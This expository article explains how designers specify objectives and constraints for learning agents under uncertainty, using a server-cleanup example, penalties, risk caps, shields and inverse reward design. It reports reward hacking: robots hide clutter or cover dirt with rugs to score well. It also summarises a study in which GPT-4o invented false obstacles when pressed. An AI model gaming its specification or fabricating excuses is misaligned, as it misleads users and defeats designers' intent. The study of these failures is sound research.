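# Specifying objectives and constraints for learned optimisers when the problem is uncertain

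## What a specification contains and what can be uncertain about it

Specifying objectives and constraints for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stating what the system should achieve and what it must not do. Programmers used to write most of a program's behaviour by hand. For a system that learns, they write a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well on that measure. If the designers want something but leave it out of the measure, training may not produce it.

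Designers often have to write the measure early, before they know how the system's surroundings will react to it or how they would weigh one kind of harm against another. Decision theorists assign probabilities to some of these unknowns. Others are hard to treat this way, and a designer who confuses the two kinds will use the wrong method to resolve them.

### Clearing a shared server

A small example illustrates the differences. An agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own) must free 200 GB on a shared server without deleting anything its users need. There are four groups of files it could delete. The groups are independent, so learning that someone needs one does not change the probability that the others are needed.

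| Group | Contents | Size | Chance that someone needs it | Expected loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Build files | 120 GB | 1% | 6 GB |
| B | Old logs | 80 GB | 5% | 30 GB |
| C | Experiment results | 150 GB | 30% | 180 GB |
| D | Personal archives | 50 GB | 60% | 360 GB |

The designer treats destroying a needed group as being as bad as losing 600 GB of disk. The expected loss in the fifth column is 600 GB multiplied by the chance in the fourth.

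Deleting groups A and B frees exactly 200 GB. The probability that nobody needs either is 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%, so an agent that deletes both has about a 6% chance of destroying something needed. Deleting C and D also frees exactly 200 GB, but the chance of doing no harm is 28%. A and B are the safest combination that reaches the target, so no plan is certain to satisfy the instruction as worded.

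### What the designer writes and what training produces

The specification is everything the designer gives the system to define success: the objective, the constraints, and any tests, instructions and grading rules. Some writers, including Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also count the definitions of the environment, the sensors and the actuators as part of it.

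An objective is a quantity that the system should make as large as possible, such as the number of gigabytes freed on the server. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and here it is probably closer to "everyone has room to work and nobody has lost anything". Gigabytes freed is a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of the true one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example, in which a designer who wants a clean house rewards a robot for keeping visible clutter low, and the robot may then hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking: a system scores well on the specification by means that its designers did not intend. The server agent could game its specification by moving the logs onto a colleague's disk.

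A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet regardless of its score on the objective, such as "delete nothing that people need". The designer of the server agent would presumably also object if it uninstalled the backup software to save space, but nobody thought to write a constraint against it. Dharna and colleagues treat underspecified rewards and unarticulated constraints as separate sources of bad behaviour. The distinction is useful because a designer can fix a poor proxy by measuring something better, but somebody has to notice that a constraint is missing before adding it.

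Many systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number assigned to the agent's behaviour, such as a positive number when a robot carries a mug towards the sink and a negative one when it breaks the mug. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns that number. For the server, it might be a ten-line script that compares free space before and after. The reward rule (one point per gigabyte) can be sensible even if the script reads the wrong disk, which is why the two terms are worth distinguishing.

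Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses the system's action in each situation. Some policies act from habit. For example, an agent might delete whatever resembles the files it was rewarded for deleting before. Other policies compare possible actions or plans by how well they serve some goal and pick the best. A trained system that works in this second way is a learned optimiser. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a "learned optimizer" is a network that updates another network's weights.) Gaps in the specification matter more for a learned optimiser because it can reach plans that nobody demonstrated, while a habitual policy mostly repeats what training rewarded. A learned optimiser's goal may also differ from the one in the specification.

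### A decision process with five states

Researchers usually model step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) defines it by four components: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *P* that gives the probability of each next state for each action in each state, and a function *R* that gives the reward for each move. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a start state and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to achieve a high average return, where the return of a run is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + ….

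Take the old logs, group B, by themselves. Five states are enough:

- the logs are on disk and the agent has not asked about them;
- the owner has released them;
- the owner has claimed them;
- the logs are gone and nobody misses them;
- the logs are gone and somebody needed them.

The agent can delete, ask or keep. If it deletes at once, it gets 80 with probability 0.95 and 80 − 600 = −520 with probability 0.05, for an average of 76 − 26 = 50. If it asks first, it gets nothing on that step, and on the next step it deletes released logs for 80 or leaves claimed ones alone for 0. With γ = 0.9, asking returns 0.9 × 0.95 × 80 = 68.4 on average, so the best policy is to ask and then delete only what the owner releases.

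The discount factor γ determines whether the agent asks before deleting. Below about 0.66 (50 divided by 76), deleting at once scores higher, so the agent stops asking. A designer might well have chosen γ to keep training stable, without considering that it also affects whether the agent consults people.

In the instance, "don't delete what people need" is represented by a penalty of 600. A constrained Markov decision process instead tracks cost separately and keeps its expected value under a threshold.

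### Four kinds of uncertainty

Any number in that calculation could be wrong, and so could the list of states.

Uncertainty about how the world responds is uncertainty about the sizes and the percentages. The chance that someone needs the logs may be 12% rather than 5%. A running program might still have the log files open, in which case many operating systems will not free the space until the program closes them, and the agent gains nothing today by deleting them. The philosophers Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, would separate these two questions of fact. In their terms, not knowing whether anyone needs the logs is state uncertainty, and not knowing what deletion will bring about is option uncertainty.

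In this example, uncertainty about how much each outcome matters is uncertainty about the penalty of 600. Deleting the experiment results in group C gains 150 GB and carries an expected penalty of 180, so a designer who trades one against the other leaves them alone. But the break-even penalty is 150 divided by 0.3, or 500. If the designer lowers the penalty from 600 to 450, group C becomes worth deleting, although no fact about the server has changed. The break-even penalty for the logs is 1,600, so the exact figure hardly matters there. It is also odd to apply the same penalty to build files, which a program can usually regenerate overnight, and personal archives, which may have no other copy.

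Marklund and colleagues attribute this kind of uncertainty entirely to lack of time. They assume that a person could in principle write out their own preferences but has not yet done the work. They call the resulting doubt specification uncertainty, to distinguish it from empirical uncertainty about the environment. Bradley and Drechsler describe a rival view, on which someone who knows all the facts can still be unsure how good an outcome would be. If a designer has thought for a month and still cannot choose between 450 and 600, more thought would eventually settle the choice on the first view but might not on the second.

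The word "need" makes the constraint's boundary uncertain. The only copy of data for a thesis due next week is clearly needed, and leftover files from a build that crashed years ago are clearly not. A folder of results that its owner could recompute in a week falls in between, and two administrators who agree on every fact about it may still disagree about whether anyone needs it. A constraint with clear cases on both sides and no agreed line between them is a vague constraint. The table does not show this vagueness, because a figure such as 30% already assumes some reading of "need". A stricter reading might give 10%.

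The table cannot represent structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which variables exist. It has no column for the possibility that the company is being sued and its lawyers have told staff to preserve all logs from the spring. Nor does it have one for the possibility that the scripts which regenerate the build files in group A read a file in somebody's personal archive, in which case the groups are not independent. Options and outcomes can be missing just as easily. For example, the agent might be able to compress the experiment results without knowing it. Bradley and Drechsler call structural uncertainty about states of the world "state space uncertainty". Their example is the Japanese tsunami and the nuclear meltdown that followed, which most people's decision models would have omitted.

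People who build agents have drawn up partly overlapping lists, from practice, of what a specification can leave uncertain. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) concerns a robot that receives a loosely worded task in an unfamiliar place. The robot may not know which objects matter and what counts as success, where those objects are, or what physical interactions the task requires. *LHAW* (2026) sorts the information missing from agents' instructions into goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on failures across 33 tasks. When information about the expected output was missing, agents produced work that was correct under some reading but did not give users what they needed. When context was missing, they made systematically wrong assumptions.

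*LHAW* removes pieces of a task description, which is a good way to study an agent that lacks information its user has. It cannot be used to study cases where the user lacks the information too, because the description would never have contained it.

### What more data can settle

Counting past outcomes reduces uncertainty about how the world responds. If the administrators have records of 100 comparable log deletions and 5 of them caused trouble, the standard error on the 5% estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 10,000 records it is about 0.2. Agents that learn by acting can also have guarantees. Halpern and colleagues build on RMAX, an algorithm that is given every available action but not the actions' effects. With high probability, RMAX comes close to the best achievable reward in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Unknown states do little harm here because the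 agent discovers them by taking known actions.

RMAX explores by treating any action it has not tried enough as if it gave the maximum reward, which leads it to try that action. On the server, it would learn about the personal archives by deleting them, so the designer would do better to collect the data another way, from access records or by asking.

Asking the owners also helps establish how much each outcome matters. They can say how bad losing a group would be for them, and their past choices are evidence about it. If Marklund and colleagues are right, only the time people are willing to spend limits how far this doubt can be reduced. If Bradley and Drechsler are right, some doubt will remain, and the designer should use a range of valuations instead of one. Any range below 1,600 gives the same answer for the logs, but the answer for the experiment results changes within a range from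 450 to 600.

Data can also help locate a constraint's boundary. Asking administrators which of 500 folders are needed, for example, would show where they disagree. Whether more information could settle the disputed cases is an old philosophical question. Dobbe and colleagues describe one account on which a sharp line exists and further information may reveal it, and another on which no amount of information would. They reserve the term "normative indeterminacy" for cases in which no prior standard or consensus exists. In those cases, more data can show how people use the word "needed", but somebody still has to decide where to draw the line.

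Structural uncertainty is different because data cover only the variables that somebody chose to record. A record of past deletions might list size, age, owner and whether anyone complained. Ten thousand more records would add rows, but the lawyers' order would need a new column, and if the order went out last week, no past row reflects it even indirectly. The same limit appears in the mathematics. Marklund and colleagues measure an agent's performance by averaging its return over everything the designer is unsure of. The transition probabilities, starting state and reward function vary in this average, but the sets of states and actions stay fixed. Evidence can shift probability among the worlds the designer has listed, but it cannot give any to a world missing from the list.

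Bradley and Drechsler consider adding one more state, "anything else", to cover any the designer has missed. They find that this turns ignorance about the list of states into severe ignorance about the new state, because the designer does not know its consequence and has no basis for giving it a probability. They think that even this conversion fails where the consequences themselves may be unforeseen. The best choice is defined only relative to a table, and someone who suspects that the table is incomplete can no longer rely on expected utility calculated from it. Bradley and Drechsler leave open what such a person should do.

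A missing variable can still be discovered in some cases. If complaints about deleted logs jump, someone looking at the records may suspect something and ask about it. This can happen only if the omitted factor affects something in the records and someone treats the jump as a sign of a missing cause, not as noise.

Halpern and colleagues give a formal version of "may never". Their result concerns unknown actions, but its structure carries over to unknown variables. They give the agent a special "explore" move that sometimes reveals an action it was unaware of, and they show that whether the agent is sure to find the action eventually depends on how the chance of discovery changes with repeated attempts. If exploring succeeds 1% of the time however often it has failed, the chance of still having found nothing after 500 attempts is under 1%. But the chance of success might instead fall with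 each failure, as it might for someone who looks for a proof and grows more doubtful that one exists. If it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on, the chance of never succeeding is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to one half, so even an agent with unlimited time misses the action half the time. In their setting the impossibility holds even when the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would give.

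### Problems that nobody can state in full beforehand

The suspicion that some problems have no complete statement is older than machine learning. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber in 1973, called the problems of social policy "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what a planner needs to know about it depends on which solutions the planner has in mind. The planner also cannot tell when the work is finished, and each attempt has consequences that nobody can fully undo.

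Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, was more hopeful. He listed what people usually require of a well structured problem, including a definite and mechanical test for proposed solutions, a representation that covers every state and move the solver might consider, and an accurate account of what actions do in the real world. The server task falls short on all of these; for example, there is no mechanical test for "need". Tasks that look much tidier, such as chess, also fall short. In principle every chess position has a best move, but no practical program can compute it, so the program maximises an approximate score and has to revise its assessment whenever the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that all problems are ill structured at first and become well structured as people prepare them for a solver.

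Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. Nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider (Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides). The architect works on one piece at a time, and in doing so finds further requirements from memory, reference books or specialists. Thinking about the heating, for example, brings up the lowest outdoor temperature to expect. The problem is well structured at any given moment but keeps changing, and Simon saw no reason why a machine with a large memory could not work in the same way. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) re-examined the claim after four decades of further research and supported it, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

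This divides cases of structural uncertainty into two kinds. A learned optimiser trained on a great deal of text has very probably met the idea that lawyers can order a company to preserve records. In Simon's terms, the requirement is in memory and needs something to evoke it. He noted that this can fail, because some criteria are never evoked during the design and the designer loses track of others after satisfying them once. He also noted that a solver tends to fit new information into the categories it already has. The private file that the build scripts depend on is a harder case, because the agent has no memory of it and can learn of it only from the server or from a person.

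Simon's method also depends on finding missing constraints before taking an action that can't be undone. An architect who remembers the winter temperature late can redraw the plans. But Simon himself pointed out that a chess player can take back a move in analysis and not in a real game, and deletion without a backup can't be taken back either. If the lawyers' order comes to light only after the logs are deleted, the agent can correct its description of the problem but can't recover the logs.

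## Choosing between a penalty, a strict limit and a limit on risk

The server agent's designer has to turn "delete nothing that people need" into a form that a program can apply. The calculations so far used a penalty of 600 GB for every needed group that the agent destroys. The designer could also limit the average harm, cap the probability of any harm, or write a rule that a separate program enforces. The agent can choose different plans from the same facts, depending on which form the designer uses.

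The table lists the plans relevant to the comparison. *G* is the number of gigabytes freed, *N* is the number of needed groups destroyed, and E[…] is the average over all possible outcomes.

| Groups deleted | *G* | Chance that *N* is at least 1 | E[*N*] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 GB | 1% | 0.01 |
| A and B | 200 GB | 5.95% | 0.06 |
| A and C | 270 GB | 30.7% | 0.31 |
| A, B and C | 350 GB | 34.2% | 0.36 |
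| All four | 400 GB | 73.7% | 0.96 |

### A price on harm

With a penalty, the agent maximises E[*G* − λ*N*], where λ is the price of destroying one needed group. Because the penalties add up, the agent can judge each group separately, and it deletes a group if the group's size exceeds λ times the chance that someone needs it. At a price of 600 it deletes A and B. At 400 it also deletes the experiment results in group C, whose break-even price is 500. (This assumes that space beyond the 200 GB target still counts. If the objective stopped rewarding space at 200 GB, the agent would have no reason to touch C at either price.)

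To use a penalty, the designer must know how much gain in the objective would make up for the harm. Training must also include a way to detect the harm, or the agent will never receive the penalty.

Setting a penalty does not fix how much risk the agent takes. If the experiment results filled 400 GB, the agent would delete them even with the penalty set at 600, because the expected penalty would be only 180. A designer who tuned the penalty on one server until the behaviour looked right could get a much riskier plan on another.

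### A budget for average harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a threshold *d*. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, traces the model to work by Altman in 1999. For the server, the agent maximises E[*G*] subject to E[*N*] ≤ *d*. The designer no longer needs a price, but does need to choose a budget and to have a signal that measures the cost. (If nobody can write that signal down, the agent has to learn it.)

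Training algorithms usually bring the price back as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that the algorithm adjusts until the agent meets the budget. The agent maximises E[*G*] − λ(E[*N*] − *d*), and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[*N*] − *d*))

Here η is a step size. The price rises when average harm exceeds the budget and falls when there is budget to spare.

Suppose the budget is 0.10, the step size is 1,000 and the penalty per unit of harm starts at 400. In the first round the agent deletes A, B and C. Average harm is 0.36, so the penalty rises by 260 to 660. The agent now deletes only A and B, which leaves 0.04 of the budget unused, so the penalty falls by 40 a round. Once it is below 500, the agent deletes C again. In the long run the agent deletes C in two rounds out of fifteen.

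A better algorithm would stop cycling but settle on much the same behaviour. The best policy under this budget is to delete A and B every time and delete C at random with probability 2/15. That uses the budget exactly and frees 220 GB on average. The constraint applies only to the average, so it permits a run that destroys the only copy of someone's results if enough other runs do no harm. Someone who manages thousands of similar servers might accept this, but the owner of the results probably would not.

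The same example shows how constrained training can break a limit while the agent is learning. The penalty on harm rises only after the algorithm has measured too much of it, and in the first round average harm was more than three times the budget. If the agent was training on the real server, the penalty rose too late to protect the files affected in that round. A new agent also has to try some harmful actions before it learns that they are harmful. Osei cites a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues that guarantees the constraint at every update, but that constraint also applies only to expected harm.

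### A penalty in a cleaning gridworld

Osei tested a penalty in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover the patch with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so a covered patch scores as highly as a clean square. The true objective counts only deliveries to the bin.

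Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt it found averaged 24.0 on the sensor and made no deliveries. The policy that actually cleaned averaged almost the same sensor score, 23.9, and made 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes of 40 steps, using the sensor's score as the reward. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. In a test run, the trained robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei trained a second robot with an added penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. After 800 episodes, it covered nothing, delivered two patches, picked up a third without delivering it and left the fourth alone.

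Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but it is a penalty in the sense used above, because its weight stayed fixed and there was no threshold. The results come from one test run of each robot on a single layout, so they do not show how often gaming occurs with or without the penalty. The comparison also favoured the penalised robot, which had 300 more episodes and drew half of every training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote those demonstrations partway through training and the robot's true performance fell back towards the baseline, so the deliveries were probably due in large part to the demonstrations. A smaller problem is that Osei gives the baseline robot a sensor score of 23, but a grid with 20 clean squares at the start and 2 covered patches should score 22.

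The paper also proves that, in this world, the points a robot gains on the sensor always equal its deliveries plus its cost. The baseline robot gained 2 points, with 0 deliveries and a cost of 2, and the penalised robot gained 3 points, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. If a program kept the cost of every episode at or below *K*, deliveries could never fall more than *K* short of the sensor points gained. The fixed penalty, by contrast, only encourages low cost on average. Osei did not train a robot with the strict limit.

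The identity also means that anyone who can compute the cost can subtract it from the sensor points and get the number of deliveries, so the designer could have rewarded deliveries directly. The penalty worked in a case where the designer already knew both ways of cheating and could detect them. It would not have applied to a robot that found another way, such as blocking the sensor.

### A cap on the probability of harm

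A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong. The server agent would maximise E[*G*] subject to Pr(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable risk. With δ = 10%, it deletes A and B and frees 200 GB. With δ = 5%, it can delete only A and frees 120 GB.

The designer must know the probabilities, including how they depend on each other. The combined risk is 5.95% only if the need for build files is independent of the need for logs. If people needed the build files only when they also needed the logs, the combined risk would be exactly 5%, and the stricter cap would allow both groups.

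The designer must also choose the cap. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express limits of this kind in a formal logic. One of their examples requires an agent to reach its goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. Their algorithm then improves a policy's reward while keeping the formula true, although it may stop at a policy that is only locally best. They ask why the threshold should be 0.5 and not 0.51 or 0.99, and answer that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable. The administrators of a shared server are unlikely to have done this, and are more likely to have told the designer to "keep the risk low".

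Both 5% and 10% are reasonable readings of "low", and raising the cap from 5% to 10% frees another 80 GB. Caps of 10% and 30% produce the same plan, because no combination that frees more than 200 GB has a risk below 30.7%. A vague threshold therefore affects the result only if the plan changes somewhere within the vague range. The designer can find where the plan changes and ask the administrators whether they would accept a risk of about 6% in return for another 80 GB, without having to define "low" in general.

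The probabilities are often uncertain too. A worst-case or robust constraint replaces each uncertain number with a range and requires the limit to hold everywhere in it, so the largest value of Pr(*N* ≥ 1) over the range must be at most δ. Suppose the records on the old logs are poor, and the chance that someone needs them could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. At 15%, deleting A and B has a risk of 1 − 0.99 × 0.85, or 15.85%, so under the 10% cap the agent plans to delete only A. It drops B from the plan whenever the top of the range is above about 9.1%.

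For this form, the designer must know the bounds but not which values inside them are likely. If the bounds are too wide, the agent may do nothing useful, and if they are too narrow, the guarantee is false. For example, a range based on past access requests would be too narrow because it would not include the lawyers' order to preserve the logs.

### Rules and shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect, and blocks or changes any action that would break a rule. For the server, the rule might be that the agent may delete a file only if its owner has released it. In the five-state example, the shield would remove the option of deleting logs before asking. The agent would then ask at any discount factor above zero, whereas without the shield it stops asking when the discount factor falls below about 0.66.

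Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply the idea to robots. They write rules in Signal Temporal Logic, which can express requirements such as "stay below this speed throughout" or "visit the charger at least once in the next ten minutes". In one example, a surveillance drone earns reward for flying over certain areas and must periodically visit a charging station on a moving vehicle. They argue that putting the charging rule into the reward would not be enough, because an agent that learns by trial and error can break the rule early in training. They leave the reward unchanged and add a correction to each control input, so that the rule holds in every training episode.

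The correction depends on how much spare time the robot has. Suppose the robot must reach the charger within 20 seconds. The charger is 100 m away and can move at up to 2 m/s, so in the worst case the robot has to cover 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 m. If the robot's top speed is 10 m/s and wind can slow it by up to 2 m/s, the trip takes at most 140 / 8 = 17.5 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds. The robot can explore while it has spare time, and the correction keeps the spare time from falling below zero.

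This requires the designer to know a lot about the physics. Yüksel and colleagues assume that the robot can move in any direction without turning first, and that bounds on the disturbance and the charger's speed are known. They say that a vehicle that has to turn first would need different formulas. The guarantee also fails if a bound is wrong, for example if the vehicle carrying the charger drives faster than expected. They demonstrate the method in simulation.

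For the server, the difficulty is recognising which actions destroy data. A shield that blocks delete commands would not stop an agent from overwriting a file with an empty one.

A system can also follow a rule where the rule no longer serves its purpose. On 7 March 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped beside the train tracks at a level crossing and was past the crossing gate when the train went by, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. It had no passengers, according to ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026). Waymo said the car had been "acting conservatively" once the red light began to flash, as reported in Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*. The car was travelling at 22 mph, began to slow about 13 metres from the gate, and stopped more than 2.5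 metres from the tracks, which its software classed as a safe distance. Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*.

By Waymo's account, the car behaved as if its rule were "stop when the lights flash". The purpose of stopping is to keep cars away from trains, but this rule does not distinguish a stop before the gate from a stop beyond it. A rule that does is "never be between the gate and the tracks when a train is coming". The car could probably have satisfied both rules, because stopping within 13 metres from 22 mph takes a deceleration of about 3.7 m/s², which is firm braking but within an ordinary car's ability on a dry road.

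Some accounts of such cases claim more than the evidence supports. *Lecture notes* for a doctoral seminar on hard constraints describe an unnamed incident in which a Waymo blocked train tracks because it obeyed a red light that was irrelevant to its situation. The Austin car does not fit this description, since it stopped short of the rails and its light was relevant. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* reported that the company had not explained why one of its cars drove along light-rail tracks in Phoenix.

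A San Diego case from November 2026 is almost the reverse of the Austin one. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* describes a Waymo that got stuck on trolley tracks, apparently after a wrong turn. As a train approached, the car reversed through a lowered barrier, which broke a rule but got it clear of the train. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported that the transit agency was investigating.

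### Constraints that cannot all be met

The 200 GB target and the 5% cap are each reasonable, but no plan available to the server agent satisfies both. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, call this mutual exclusivity, where the constraints are coherent but the available actions do not allow full compliance. They distinguish it from unsatisfiability, where the rules contradict each other whatever the circumstances. Designers can often find contradictory rules before deployment, but Jones and colleagues think it infeasible to anticipate every situation in an open-ended world that would prevent full compliance.

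The simplest remedy is to rank the constraints, so that the agent satisfies a lower one only as far as the higher ones allow. If the cap comes first, the agent deletes A and falls 80 GB short of the target. If the target comes first, it deletes A and B. The designer only has to choose the order of the constraints, not how much weight to give each one.

Jones and colleagues describe a case in which ranking duties does not help. Pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and a drone ship with a duty to protect all of them can reach only one. The duty to each ship is the same, so there is nothing to rank. The researchers compared three rules over 1,000 simulated attacks: go to the nearest ship, go to the ship with the highest ransom, or go where the drone ship would save the most ransom on average. The last rule did best, as expected, because the score was the amount of ransom saved.

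Another of their simulations shows a problem with pure trade-offs. A drone ship is returning to base on urgent orders when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard, and it lacks the fuel to search indefinitely. A policy that weighs rescue against return will sometimes find the sailor and then turn back. Jones and colleagues argue that this breaks a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once the rescuers have seen the person. A policy that could give up a search but never abandoned a sailor it had spotted did almost as well on both measures. The norm rests on earlier research and their own judgment, since they did not ask people what the ship should do.

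A designer can also relax a constraint by allowing a violation of size *s* and subtracting a penalty for it from the objective. The server agent would then maximise E[*G*] − *ws* subject to Pr(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ δ + *s*, where *w* is the penalty per unit of risk above δ. To reach 200 GB, it needs to exceed the 5% cap by 0.95 percentage points. The designer must know which constraints may be violated and how large each penalty should be, and a strict limit was supposed to avoid the need to set a penalty.

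Waymo relaxes some traffic rules in this way. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. Drivers should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic, and the company says that its cars now go around the truck. They may not do so reliably. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymos queuing behind a van in San Francisco in November 2026, and infers from a video that a double solid line was the cause.

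An agent still has to do something when its requirements conflict, even if it has no ranking of them and no permission to relax any. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studied this with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model played roles such as a bank's billing agent. It had to help customers, but a diagram of permitted steps did not allow the step that the customer's request required. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels of pressure, the researchers removed the agent's honest options one by one.

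At the first four levels, the agent did not invent an obstacle in any of 360 turns, but it broke other rules. It revealed information 62 times and dropped its assigned character 26 times. When the prompts left out the billing data and warned the agent against breaking character, it began to make things up. In one reply it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer record system and the billing module, although its prompt mentioned no billing module. Of eight 60-turn sessions at two of the higher levels, six contained invented obstacles, in 1 to 30 turns each.

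The prompts may have encouraged some of the fabrication. Each level added to the previous level's instructions, and two of the early levels permitted plausible explanations or hinted at inventing them. The agent invented nothing under those instructions alone, but they were still present at the highest levels, where no honest answer satisfied every rule, so the two effects cannot be separated. The counts also depend on a judgment about what qualifies as fabrication. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the agent citing nonexistent "audit restrictions" at the fifth level, yet count no fabrication there. They tested only one model and say that newer ones may behave differently.

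Giving the agent the correct billing data partway through a conversation restored honest answers only if the data arrived before the agent had been inventing obstacles for several turns. Each condition had only one trial, but if the result holds, it is safer to give an agent an honest way to refuse at the start than to correct it later.

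## Inferring the intended objective from an imperfect one

Penalties, budgets and caps limit the harm an agent does while it pursues an objective. With each of these, the agent in the server example still took its objective, gigabytes freed, at face value. An agent could instead treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, but poor evidence about what they want in others.

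### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method starts from a list of features, which are measurable properties of what the agent does, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. For the server, the features could be the gigabytes deleted from each group of files. The rule "one point per gigabyte freed" gives every group a weight of 1. If nobody needs the experiment results in group C, 1 is also their true weight. If somebody does, deleting them is worth 150 − 600 = −450, or −3 per gigabyte. (This turns a question of fact about the server into a question about the reward, which makes sense only if the designer knew the answer when writing the rule.)

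The agent also needs a model of how designers choose rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that the designer truly values in the training environment:

P(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *w*·φ(*v*, *M*))

Here *w* is the list of true weights, *v* is the list the designer wrote, and *M* is the environment the designer had in mind. φ(*v*, *M*) is the average value of each feature when an agent optimises *v* in *M*. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a very high β the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward after seeing the written one:

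P(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ P(*v* | *w*, *M*) × P(*w*)

Suppose the designer could have written one of two rules. The first gives a point for every gigabyte freed, and the second does the same but gives no points for deleting experiment results. Take β = 0.01 per gigabyte, and suppose first that the test servers did contain experiment results. An agent following the first rule would delete them, which has a true value of 150 if nobody needs them and −450 if somebody does. An agent following the second rule would leave them, which has a true value of 0. If nobody needs the results, the designer would write the first rule with probability e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1), or 82%. If somebody does, the probability is 1.1%. Seeing the first rule would therefore cut the chance that somebody needs group C from 30% to about 0.6%.

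If the designer tested "gigabytes freed" only on servers without experiment results, both rules would produce the same behaviour in those tests. The designer would then be equally likely to write either rule, whether or not anybody needs the results. The written rule would therefore give no evidence about group C, and the chance would stay at 30%.

Some models of imperfect rewards don't use the environment to interpret the written reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, treats the written reward as a random signal of the true one and assumes that, given the true reward, the signal is independent of the environment.

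The arithmetic is easy with two rules, but with infinitely many the agent has to add up the scores of all the rewards the designer might have written, and solve a planning problem to get each score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One adds up only a random sample of rewards. The other works out how an agent would behave under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from demonstrations.

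### Acting on several possible rewards

If an agent maximises the average over its posterior, deleting group C is worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 450 = −30, so it leaves the group alone. As before, it would delete the group if the designer lowered the penalty to 450.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more cautious agent, which draws a set of possible rewards from the posterior and picks the plan whose worst score across the set is highest. For group C, the worst score is −450 at the original penalty and −300 at the lower one, so the agent leaves the results alone at either penalty.

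How cautious this method makes the agent depends on how many rewards it draws. Suppose the table's 1% and 5% are the chances, after testing, that somebody still needs the build files and the logs. With 20 independent draws, the agent has a 99.9% chance of drawing at least one reward under which somebody needs group C, compared with 64% for the logs and 18% for the build files. With 1,000 draws, it would almost certainly leave every group alone and free nothing. A designer who increases the number of draws to make the calculation more accurate therefore also makes the agent more cautious.

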